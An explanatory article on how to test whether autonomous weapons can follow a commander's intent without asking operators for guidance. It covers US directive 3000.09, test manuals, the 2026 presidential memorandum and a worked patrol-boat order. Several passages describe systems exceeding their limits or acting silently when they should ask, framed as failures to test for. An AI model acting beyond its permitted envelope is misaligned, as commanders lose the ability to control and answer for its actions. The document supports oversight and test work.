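# Testing Whether an Autonomous Weapon Can Follow a Commander's Intent Without Calling Back

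## What it means for a weapon to act on a commander's intent

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. Armed forces want drones, missiles and uncrewed vehicles that keep serving that purpose after the radio link has failed, or when events move too fast for a person to approve each step. Testing whether a particular weapon can do this is difficult because the behaviour appears only in situations that the orders don't cover.

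The demand is real. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a new command for autonomous and robotic forces. The Pentagon aims to establish it on 1 October 2027 but needs Congress to pass legislation first.

### Intent and mission command among people

Suppose a company is ordered to seize a bridge by dawn, and the intent is for a relief column to cross the river that morning. During the night the enemy blows up the bridge. The company can no longer carry out the order, but the column still needs to cross, so a competent captain starts looking for a ford. Suppose instead that the bridge still stands and the captain learns that the column has turned back. The order is now easy to carry out but probably pointless. A competent captain gets on the radio or, if the radio is dead, thinks hard before risking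 lives to take the bridge.

Armies that rely on this kind of conduct call it mission command. In 2012 the U.S. Army defined it as the use of mission orders "to enable disciplined initiative within the commander's intent". The U.S. Army's 2019 manual, *Mission Command*, replaced that text. The U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command* lists the manual's seven principles as competence, trust, shared understanding, mission orders, commander's intent, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance.

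In *Initiative and Intent*, an Army monograph of the late 1990s, Ryan dates the practice to the eighteenth century, when dispersed and fast-moving battlefields forced commanders to decentralise their decisions. Army doctrine, as excerpted in The Lightning Press' *ADRP 6-0 Mission Command (2012)*, adds that no one person knows enough to make every important decision, or can keep up with the number of decisions in combat. Routes become impassable, units use supplies at unexpected rates, and the enemy does not act as predicted.

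The captain at the river relies on more than the order itself. After long training together, the captain can guess how the colonel would decide. The captain knows that troops can cross at a ford instead of a bridge, and knows limits that no colonel would bother to write down, such as not shelling the hospital beside the ford. A captain can also notice being out of their depth, refuse an unlawful order, and face a court afterwards. Software may lack any of these. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, go further and claim that present AI systems cannot accurately interpret intent at all. They offer no test result for this, and the two works they cite for it date from 2020, so it is better to check the claim than to treat it as a finding.

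Human subordinates do what their commander expects less often than the doctrine suggests. In an experiment with four active-duty US Army battalions, researchers gave each of sixteen company commanders two reports of changed situations and recorded how they would respond. The battalion commanders, who had written the intent, first said what response they expected and then judged whether their subordinates' choices matched it. They found a match in 17 of the 32 cases, and three of those matches were coincidences. A mismatch need not mean that the company commander chose badly, since a subordinate may have had a better idea. But proposals to hold a machine to "the standard of a good subordinate" should account for the fact that these subordinates matched their commander's expectations only about half the time.

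### Levels of weapon autonomy, and the call-back

Most of the debate uses terms from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the United States. The definition of an autonomous weapon system given above comes from this directive. A semi-autonomous weapon system should engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, though the software may still track, identify and prioritise targets, time the shot, and home in. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed so that an operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

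The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, is the standard example of the supervised kind. According to Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a person normally controls the gun directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when more missiles or aircraft are coming in than a human can track. Academic writers more often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones.

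These labels describe how a force uses a weapon as much as how the weapon is designed. Anduril, an American defence company, makes the Altius drone, which can run a whole mission by itself, and markets it as having an operator on the loop. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator still made the final decision to engage, so the drone was being used under a semi-autonomous policy.

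A weapon can be autonomous in the Pentagon's sense without following a commander's intent. In the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could already find and attack radar emitters without anyone choosing the particular radar. It arguably meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, but it has no representation of why anyone wanted the radar destroyed. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says both that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a weapon and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. These statements are consistent if the first refers to a weapon that receives a goal and works out how to achieve it, and the second to one that only picks and strikes a target. Only the first kind of weapon fully raises the question of whether it can follow a commander's intent.

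A call-back is a request from the system to a human for permission or guidance before it continues. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's directive, a system that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended must either end the engagement or call back to "obtain additional operator input". If the radio link is dead, it can only end the engagement. The 2012 version of the directive stated explicitly that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not select new targets by itself if communications failed.

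Just Security describes a case in which calling back would matter. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the formation scatters to seek cover before the swarm arrives. The order does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and the commander's intent might support either answer. The swarm should search if the commander wanted those tanks destroyed, but it could return if the commander wanted to break up an attack, because the tanks have already stopped attacking. A ten-second exchange with the brigade would resolve the question, provided that the link works and somebody is free to answer.

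### The case for fewer call-backs

The radio link between an unmanned system and its operator often fails. CSIS calls this "tether" the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, because most of them crash or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance cuts it. A weapon that needs permission to act is useless where an enemy has blocked its communications.

According to CSIS, it typically takes three to six people for one small Ukrainian or Russian drone to hit a target: a pilot for each drone in the package, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer preparing the payload, and a commander deciding whether to strike. No force can fly thousands of drones at once with that many people per strike. Fewer call-backs would not free all of them, because the engineer would still have to prepare the payload. In *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*,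 Cipher Brief columnist Joey Gagnard describes the aim as going from one pilot per platform to one pilot for many. In his terms, the commander delegates control to the machine but keeps command, including all responsibility for what happens.

Speed is the reason people cite most for letting a weapon act on a commander's intent without calling back. In May 2026 Annett and Giordano, both of the US National Defense University, argued in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that a request for final approval arrives too late to give a human much control, because the software has already positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving few options. But requiring approval for every intermediate step would lose the speed that made the software attractive. They propose building the commander's intent into the software beforehand, as constraints and weightings that shape every step. They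 give a mathematical sketch of how this might work but no trial of it. Eight months earlier, they had wanted immediate human approval for target engagement and had considered the delay acceptable.

Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, makes the best case against insisting on call-backs. He argues that human judgment over force belongs before launch. When a pilot fires a radar-guided missile today, a commander has authorised the use of force, the pilot has judged that this is the moment to fire, and the missile then finds its target alone. Those two human decisions remain even if the missile has a smarter seeker and flies where communications are down. Horowitz applies the same reasoning to an uncrewed aircraft ordered to attack enemy bombers in an active war zone, where the commander who authorised the mission is accountable for it. Requiring a human in the loop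 at the moment of impact would demand something that existing weapons do not provide.

A missile's flight is short, so the world at impact resembles the world at launch, but the scattered tanks show how much can change in only twenty minutes. Horowitz partly concedes that the argument for judgment before launch has limits. He treats an autonomous tank as a much harder case that would probably need heavy oversight and a narrow mission, and he proposes as a rule of thumb that autonomy suits "cleaner" battlefields. Even the uncrewed aircraft's software must first have gone through rigorous testing and shown that it can tell the right aircraft from others. The argument therefore depends heavily on what the commander could have learned from tests.

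### The case against

In a joint critique of the 2023 directive, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic call for "meaningful human control". They prefer the word "control" because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act that can stop a weapon. A judgment made before launch, with no way to stop the weapon afterward, meets only the first part of that standard. They would prohibit weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without such control, prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and regulate the rest. They report that more than 70 countries and the International Committee of the Red Cross also consider a new treaty with prohibitions and restrictions necessary and urgent. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes resistance from industry, where the AI company Anthropic rejected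 contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

Critics have good reason to object to the wording. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Human Rights Watch points out that the directive doesn't say what level is appropriate or who decides. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the setting. "Meaningful human control" is no more precise, as Just Security observes, so a tester could not measure either phrase on a range. Horowitz also objects that "meaningful human control" implies a degree of supervision that many precision-guided weapons already lack.

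Supporters say that a human is always accountable, and official texts agree. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) keeps commanders accountable at every level for lawful use of AI. Such a rule can assign blame, but critics question whether the blame would be deserved or would hold up. Just Security finds it unclear whether a commander who approved a strike on a formation could be held responsible if the swarm hunted down single tanks and broke the laws of war in doing so. That would depend largely on whether the commander could have foreseen what the software would do when the formation broke up. Training with the system provides some of that foresight, and test results provide most of the rest.

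Critics also fear escalation. Two navies might shadow each other in a crisis, both with autonomous craft out of radio contact. If one craft classifies a warning shot as an attack and returns fire, the other side's craft could respond, and ships could be burning before either admiral hears of it. This could happen without any malfunction. Relying on intent makes the problem worse, since the purpose of a patrol in a crisis normally includes not starting a war, and whether a given act would start one depends on political news that a weapon without a link cannot receive. Human Rights Watch lists security among its concerns without working through such a case, and the argument rests more on reasoning about speed than on recorded incidents. Still, testing one weapon at a time is less able to answer this objection than any other, because the danger comes from how two sides' systems interact.

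### What testers do, and what they would have to show

Test and evaluation, or T&E, means gathering data on how a system behaves and judging it against stated criteria. Developmental tests take place while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and check the design against its specification. In operational tests, typical users try the system in realistic conditions to see whether it can perform its mission. Live, virtual and constructive (LVC) testing mixes real equipment, people in simulators and fully simulated forces. For example, one real drone might fly over a range while its software receives data on simulated enemy vehicles and an officer in a simulator answers its call-backs.

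Every test also needs a test oracle, the rule or judge that determines whether observed behaviour was correct. Testers can easily check navigation by comparing where the drone went with where it should have gone, but they have no comparable reference for intent. The battalion experiment used the commander as its oracle and took the commander's own answer before revealing the subordinate's, which guards against approving whatever turned out well. This method doesn't address the possibility that a second commander, given the same order, would answer differently.

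Before anyone believes a claim that a weapon follows intent on its own, they need evidence suited to the decision they have to make. Officials must approve the weapon, lawyers must review it, and a commander must send it out and answer for the result. The commander carries unusual weight in the United States because the 2026 White House memorandum puts accountability for AI in the military chain of command and not with outside regulators, as Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action, and steerable, meaning that people can shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. While a weapon is out of contact, nobody can monitor or correct it, so the commander has only the steering done beforehand and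 whatever evidence there is that it worked.

A low number of call-backs doesn't by itself show that a weapon can act on its commander's intent. If a drone flies fifty trial missions without asking for help, its software may have handled every surprise as the commander would have wished. But the orders may also have covered everything that happened, or the software may be unable to detect when its orders no longer cover the situation. In that last case, the drone would stay just as quiet while doing something its commander would have forbidden. Harpy, for example, never called back. Testers call it a missed call-back when a system acts alone although it should have asked, held or stopped, and a needless call-back when it asks although its orders already settled the matter. Counting requests doesn't identify either error. To find missed call-backs, the trials have to include situations in which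 going ahead is wrong, and the testers have to decide which situations those are before the drone takes off.

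## The rules that set the standard of proof

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), mainly determines how much evidence an American autonomous weapon needs before it is used in war. The directive attaches a standard of proof to its rule that a weapon must stop or ask for operator input when it cannot keep within the intended time, area and other limits. Testing, training and doctrine together must "provide sufficient confidence" that engagements will stay "consistent with commander and operator intentions". They must also give confidence that the weapon will work as anticipated against an adaptive enemy, and that its design limits both the likelihood of failures and the damage they cause.

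### How far the directive covers intent

Suppose an officer sends a drone to attack a particular air-defence battery within forty minutes and inside a ten-kilometre square. Testers can check both limits from the flight log. But if friendly infantry capture the battery after launch, the drone could destroy it and kill them without breaking either limit. The directive also mentions "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", which is broad enough to cover this case, but someone would have to write the constraint down before a tester could check it.

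The directive covers purpose mainly through its definition of an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, and it would cover the strike on the captured battery.

A drone that flies home as soon as something unexpected happens, however, has made no unintended engagement, even if its commander badly needed it to carry on. The directive's glossary partly discourages such caution by explaining that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", not never firing. Failing to call back when necessary can therefore breach the directive's central safety requirement, while calling back needlessly is at worst a performance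 shortfall.

The glossary also lists the causes of failure, including lost communications, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". So a manufacturer can't dismiss a bad test result by arguing that nobody foresaw the situation.

### "Ensure" and "sufficient confidence"

The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level of unintended engagements. It assigns oversight of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, the Pentagon's chief technology official. It also bases the amount of testing on the harm an error could do, so a weapon that only jams radars should need less evidence than one that drops bombs, though officials decide how much less.

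In the original version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the same measures had to "ensure" that weapons behaved as required. The Pentagon played down the revision. In a briefing quoted by Breaking Defense, Horowitz described the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and explained that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the new text did not radically change the old one, but considered both versions inadequate.

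The change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" still matters to testers. No finite number of trials can ensure how a weapon will behave in situations nobody has tried, so testing could never meet the 2012 standard. The 2023 standard is more realistic, but it also gives officials more discretion. Under the old wording, a single bad engagement was evidence that the measures had fallen short, whereas officials may now approve a weapon they know sometimes fails, provided they find the rate tolerable. Without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell how strict a standard the officials applied.

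The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, referred to intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 definition also drops the word "human", but the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so a weapon still cannot satisfy the rule by calling back to another piece of software.

### What the testing section requires

The directive's testing section applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, whichever purchasing route the Pentagon uses. Each must go through verification (checking that engineers built the system to its specification) and validation (checking that the specification suits the job), then realistic developmental and operational tests. Testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which arises from interactions between parts and which no one designed. If the weapon uses AI, the tests must show that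 the AI is robust "according to design requirements". If those requirements don't specify what the drone should do when its target changes hands, it can pass without anyone having tested that case.

Testing continues after the first operational test. When engineers change the software, testers must check that the change has not degraded critical safety features, using simulation and other automated tools where feasible. They must also look for new operating states. An operating state is what the system is doing, such as searching, tracking, holding or returning to base, and a "state transition matrix" records which states can lead to which others. If a drone used to hold its position whenever it lost its link, and an update lets it continue searching instead, the matrix changes, and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can require a new operational test of the whole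 system.

This is a sensible way to catch changes in how much a weapon may do alone. It works best where engineers can list the states. A neural network whose output depends on many factors at once may behave quite differently after retraining, even if its named states and permitted transitions stay the same.

### Two senior reviews

An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the development decision, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the fielding decision. The main points they must verify are these:

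| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations have shown that equipment, doctrine and training let them exercise it |
| Limits of time, area and other constraints | The design keeps engagements within them, or else the system stops or asks | No separate item |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, to a standard that reflects the possible harm | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
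| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

The gap in the fielding column is there because, oddly, the list officials use to approve fielding has no item on whether trials showed the weapon stopping or calling back when it should. The officials examined that behaviour years earlier, as a design feature. The requirement to stop or ask still applies to the weapon as general policy, and a conscientious tester would cover it when assessing performance. But the list requires only that tests have assessed performance under realistic conditions, and it sets no pass mark.

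Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive doesn't cover the science and technology phase, so laboratories can build early prototypes and try them in the field before either review. Breaking Defense noted that even the most advanced autonomous weapons programmes were still in that phase at the time. The directive's definition of fielding also excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Horowitz pointed out that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

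Approval covers a weapon as the officials reviewed it. A later version needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside the original approval. A drone approved to attack ships in open water would presumably need new approval to operate on a crowded river, even with identical software.

### Exemptions and the waiver

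Four kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews, though not the testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attack, and engage only equipment, not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment;
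- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The Phalanx gun fits the exemption for defending crewed ships. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is loose because it depends on intended use. A drone that could run the whole mission alone may escape senior review if a force declares that an operator will approve every target. Combatant commanders would need specific approval to use it outside that category later, but this safeguard relies on an order rather than a technical barrier. The directive does not apply at all to mines, cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms.

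In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews at the request of any of the officials who conduct them. The waiver clause covers only the review requirements, so the rules as written still require a weapon fielded under a waiver to go through realistic tests and to stop or ask when it cannot keep within its limits.

*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, now requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing such a waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon or technology and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified but may include a classified annex. The duty extends to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon can't escape it by replacing 3000.09. But if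 a new directive required fewer reviews, there would be fewer to waive, and Congress would receive fewer notices.

The public learns much less about these reviews. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through review or would do so. Just Security found no report that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no official statement that it hasn't. So no public case shows how much evidence reviewers have accepted as sufficient.

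### The manual for operational tests

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), known as Manual 5000.101, details how to test AI-enabled and autonomous systems, whether armed or not. It took effect on 9 December 2024. Testers must determine whether a system is effective in its mission and suitable for its users and, where relevant, how well it survives attack and how lethal it is.

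The manual requires testers to evaluate the AI model inside the complete system and together with its human users. A classifier that scores well on stored images may do worse after engineers compress it to fit a drone's small computer, and the manual specifically tells testers to consider this. They also have to examine the consequences of errors, and to record emergent behaviour and negative results as a system learns from the data it encounters. They have to evaluate new versions of the model as they appear and continue evaluating after the system enters service. The manual also sets rules for test data, including a set of data that testers withhold from developers.

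The measures it lists include how often a system correctly performs its assigned tasks, how often it performs unintended ones, and how quickly it responds. The count of unintended tasks comes closest to a count of missed call-backs. But a drone that attacks a target it should have asked about has performed its assigned task in the ordinary sense, so testers will record the error as a success unless they have classed that attack as an unintended task.

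The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, such as thousands of photographs marked "truck" or "tank". It explicitly excludes "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Generative AI includes the language models behind chatbots. The manual provides for an update once test procedures for these methods mature. Any later edition, which may change the exclusion, would appear on the Pentagon's directives website.

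The exclusion is a serious gap for this subject. Recognising a tank is a supervised-learning problem, but deciding whether to keep hunting once the tanks have scattered means choosing actions in pursuit of a goal, and developers who want software to do that are likely to turn to the methods that the manual leaves out. The exclusion does not ban those methods, and Directive 3000.09 still requires rigorous tests of any weapon with AI in it, so testers would have to test weapons that use them without a corresponding procedure in the manual.

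### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. As of 5 December 2026, no updated directive or news report of one has appeared, though the Pentagon may have finished a version that it hasn't released. The 2023 directive remains the latest public standard, and it is not known what a replacement would require on testing and human judgment.

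Plans for the new Autonomous Warfare Command have moved faster. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets a deadline of 7 January for sending the president a nominee to lead the command. According to the memo, if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Vincent's list of milestones does not include the revised directive.

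The administration argues for revision mostly on grounds of speed. In the memorandum, the White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, and argues that competitors are fielding autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It wants the yearly review because AI changes quickly. An accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), adds that AI can protect troops and make operations precise enough to reduce harm to civilians.

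The memorandum still requires "rigorous" measures, including testing and evaluation, and it told defence and intelligence officials to submit standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days, by 3 October. The public may never see these methods, since the memorandum provides for publication only "where appropriate". Its definition of robustness is stricter than anything in the 2023 directive. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", whereas the directive measures an AI system's robustness against its design requirements. If the Pentagon adopts the broader definition, testers will have to try weapons in situations that the designers did not plan for, where following intent matters most. The memorandum has no rule of its own on human judgment over the use of force.

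Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected within a week. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried revision that weakened safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. His most original point was that a host country might restrict or close American bases or refuse overflights if an American weapon killed people there, and that an adversary who understood this could trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego asked for answers to six questions by 26 June, including how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

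These objections were conditional, since nobody outside the Pentagon had seen a draft, but they identify a real ambiguity. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" without indicating which barriers are unnecessary, and an official facing a deadline could consider a long operational test unnecessary. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported a week after the letter that Gallego had received no reply. A Defense Department official told the news site that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's text does not support this, since it sets out a process for approving autonomous weapons.

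Horowitz was less worried about the revision because he trusted the military to want weapons that work, but he told NOTUS it would be useful for Congress to write into law the human role in decisions to use force. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already drafted a defence bill in June 2026 that, as Liang describes it, would turn the review process into law, specify testing criteria, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also require that weapons allow human supervision, supply monitoring data and include a way for people to intervene. It is unclear how a weapon beyond radio contact could meet those requirements. They would rule it out if they applied throughout a mission, but would add little while it acts alone if they applied only when the link works. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and neither had become law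 when Liang wrote that summer.

### Legal reviews, British rules and the UN talks

Lawyers also need test results to judge whether a weapon is lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 separately requires legal reviews, including for modifications to existing weapons. The 2026 defence act added legal reviews to the reports that Congress receives on lethal autonomous weapons.

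A lawyer reviewing a rifle can examine the gun and its ammunition and leave the choice of target to the law that governs soldiers. An autonomous weapon makes part of that choice itself, so its reviewer has to know how often the software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and what it does if people near a target raise their hands. Only tests can answer these questions, and the results hold only for the software version and surroundings tested. Article 36 prescribes no method for the review and does not require governments to publish it, so two governments can examine the same weapon, demand very different amounts of evidence, and both believe they have complied.

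Britain is a party to the protocol. Its Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, covers AI across the ministry, not just in weapons. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, the November 2024 version calls for "appropriate human oversight". The ministry's wider policy refers to "meaningful human control", achieved through human involvement that suits the context. British officials have thus adopted the campaigners' phrase, but with much the same flexibility that the Americans claim for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

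Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. A group of government experts was still working on a draft text in 2025. That September, 42 states issued a joint statement in favour of meaningful human control, which Australia did not join. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, but in July of that year Just Security judged that the talks had made only modest progress, largely because governments could not agree how to define the weapons.

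## Turning an intent into requirements that can be tested

Before testers can report whether a weapon followed its commander's intent, someone has to turn that intent into requirements that a trial can show were met or missed. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes requirements for autonomous behaviour as often "subjective, untestable, or poorly defined". Its example is a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything else. Engineers who don't specialise in autonomy may write that the arm shall not contact objects and also that it shall grasp the tool, which is an object. Or they may list the objects to avoid, though no list covers everything that might be on a workbench. Other teams delete the requirement as untestable, so the designer has to guess what is required and the tester has nothing to check.

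Orders written for people also leave out what a subordinate can be trusted to know. The guidebook advises stating these assumptions explicitly for designers and testers.

### Limits and judgments

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) contains a sample order that mixes checkable and uncheckable instructions. A commander sends an uncrewed ground vehicle to carry an injured soldier to safety and tells it to put concealment ahead of speed within the time allowed. If a route change adds more than 5% to the expected travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The vehicle then gives a "back brief", repeating the mission, route and main constraints as a human subordinate would.

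A tester can check the 5% rule with a clock. On a journey expected to take an hour, the vehicle should send a message about any detour that adds more than three minutes. "Concealment over speed" is harder to test because the commander hasn't said how much delay a given amount of concealment is worth. The tester can still offer the vehicle pairs of routes, one faster and one better hidden, and compare its choices with the commander's.

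Most orders divide the same way. Area, time, protected sites, permitted classes of action and stop conditions can be written as hard limits, which a tester checks against a map and a log. Purpose, priorities and acceptable risk need judgment, because the right action depends on facts that nobody listed beforehand. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, uses "mission autonomy" for the human side of this division, in which people decide what the system should do and under which constraints, and the machine selects and engages targets only within those constraints.

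In *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) locates human control in the decisions made before launch, as Horowitz does. He proposes a checklist that would require units to work out restrictions for each mission, because blanket restrictions would make the weapons hard to use. Testers could also take their limits straight from the checklist.

Engineers can put these instructions into software as constraints, which forbid an action, or as weights, which raise or lower its score. A weight suits a priority, but it is dangerous for a protected site because a valuable enough target could outweigh it. Annett and Giordano sketched a scheme for Breaking Defense in which a weighting function preserves slow-changing elements, such as commander's intent and policy limits, and damps or amplifies quick reactions to events. They don't show how to turn an officer's sentence into a number, and until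 someone does, a tester can't check whether the number is right.

Software can do some of the translation. *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (2022) represents intent as a set of goals and constraints. It uses a dataset of over 1,000 examples from the board game Risk, and its model extracted goals and constraints from written strategies better than the average human interpreter. That is encouraging for drafting requirements, but Risk has a fixed board and published rules, and the experiment measured how well the model interpreted strategies, not whether any system acted on them correctly.

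### An order for a patrol boat

Suppose a navy uses an uncrewed patrol boat to screen the approach to a harbour, where enemy uncrewed attack craft have been trying to reach the ferries. "Intercept" means stopping a craft by force. An invented order might read:

> *Purpose:* Ferries must be able to use the harbour tonight and tomorrow. At 06:00 the ferries and terminal should be undamaged and the dredged channel open.\
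> *Task:* Screen the approach from 22:00 to 06:00. You may follow and warn any craft. Intercept only uncrewed attack craft.\
> *Priorities:* Protect the ferries first, then the terminal, then yourself. Accept the loss of the patrol boat to save a ferry.\
> *Limits:* Stay inside the marked box. Use no force within 500 metres of the hospital ship, or when anyone is within 200 metres of the target. Treat any craft you cannot identify as crewed.\
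> *Stop:* Return to base at 06:00, or earlier if you receive the recall signal, lose your position fix or reach your fuel reserve.

The tester can turn much of this into a list of breaches:

| Limit | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|
| Area | Leaving the marked box during the patrol |
| Time | Using force before 22:00 or after 06:00 |
| Protected site | Using force within 500 metres of the hospital ship |
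| Permitted action | Intercepting anything except an uncrewed attack craft |
| People nearby | Using force with anyone within 200 metres of the target |
| Stop conditions | Continuing the patrol after a recall, a lost position fix or reaching the fuel reserve |

The tester should take the boat's position from the range's own tracking equipment. If the boat has lost its position fix, its log may show it inside the box when it is a kilometre outside.

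Testers should record separately whether the boat kept to the limit on permitted action and whether its decision was reasonable given its sensor data. Testers know which craft are uncrewed because they put them in the water, but the boat has only its sensors. If it intercepts a crewed craft that looked empty, it has broken the limit, even if a careful human with the same sensor picture would have made the same mistake. Officials deciding on approval need to know about the breach whatever its cause, while engineers need to know whether to fix the sensors or the decision-making.

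Together the limits define the permission envelope, the set of actions the software may take at a given moment without new human input. The envelope shrinks when a fishing boat drifts close to a target, and from 06:00 it no longer includes interception. The software uses the purpose and priorities to choose among the actions that remain.

### What the boat should do

The radio link is dead in each of the following situations, which sets aside the separate problem of scoring call-backs.

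In one test case, an uncrewed attack craft enters the box at 02:00 and heads for a ferry. Nobody is near the attack craft, and the hospital ship is far away. The order clearly requires the patrol boat to intercept, so the boat fails the test if it carries on patrolling. If the attack craft turns round and leaves the box, the patrol boat must let it go.

Later the boat finds a capsized dinghy with someone clinging to it. The order doesn't mention rescue. Devitt (2023) discusses a similar case, an autonomous vessel near a stranded boat, in *Meaningful Human Command* (a book chapter that shares its main title with the 2026 paper), and points out that commanders answer for inaction as well as action. The patrol boat could stand by the dinghy with its lights on, or it could mark the position, continue screening and report as soon as the link returns. Good officers might choose differently depending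 on how likely they thought another attack was, but none would treat the person as a threat or leave without recording the position. If a lawyer concludes that the law of the sea settles the matter, the commander should add the answer to the order.

The letter of an order conflicts with its purpose when an attack craft is heading for an empty breakwater and the patrol boat can intercept it only in the dredged channel. Every limit in the order allows the interception, and the task seems to call for it. But a wreck in the channel would shut the ferries in for days, and the commander would much rather lose a few metres of breakwater.

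An action that serves the purpose can also break a limit. Suppose that at 06:01 an attack craft is bearing down on a loaded ferry a kilometre off. The patrol boat could stop the craft, but the time limit forbids this. A human captain might act and explain afterwards. For software, the safer rule is that the purpose can narrow the permission envelope but never widen it. The stop-or-ask rule in Directive 3000.09 takes a similar approach. If software could set limits aside whenever doing so seemed to serve the purpose, neither a lawyer nor a tester could rely on any of them. The ferry may be lost under this rule, and a commander who finds that unacceptable should write a different time limit, perhaps one that runs until a relief boat arrives.

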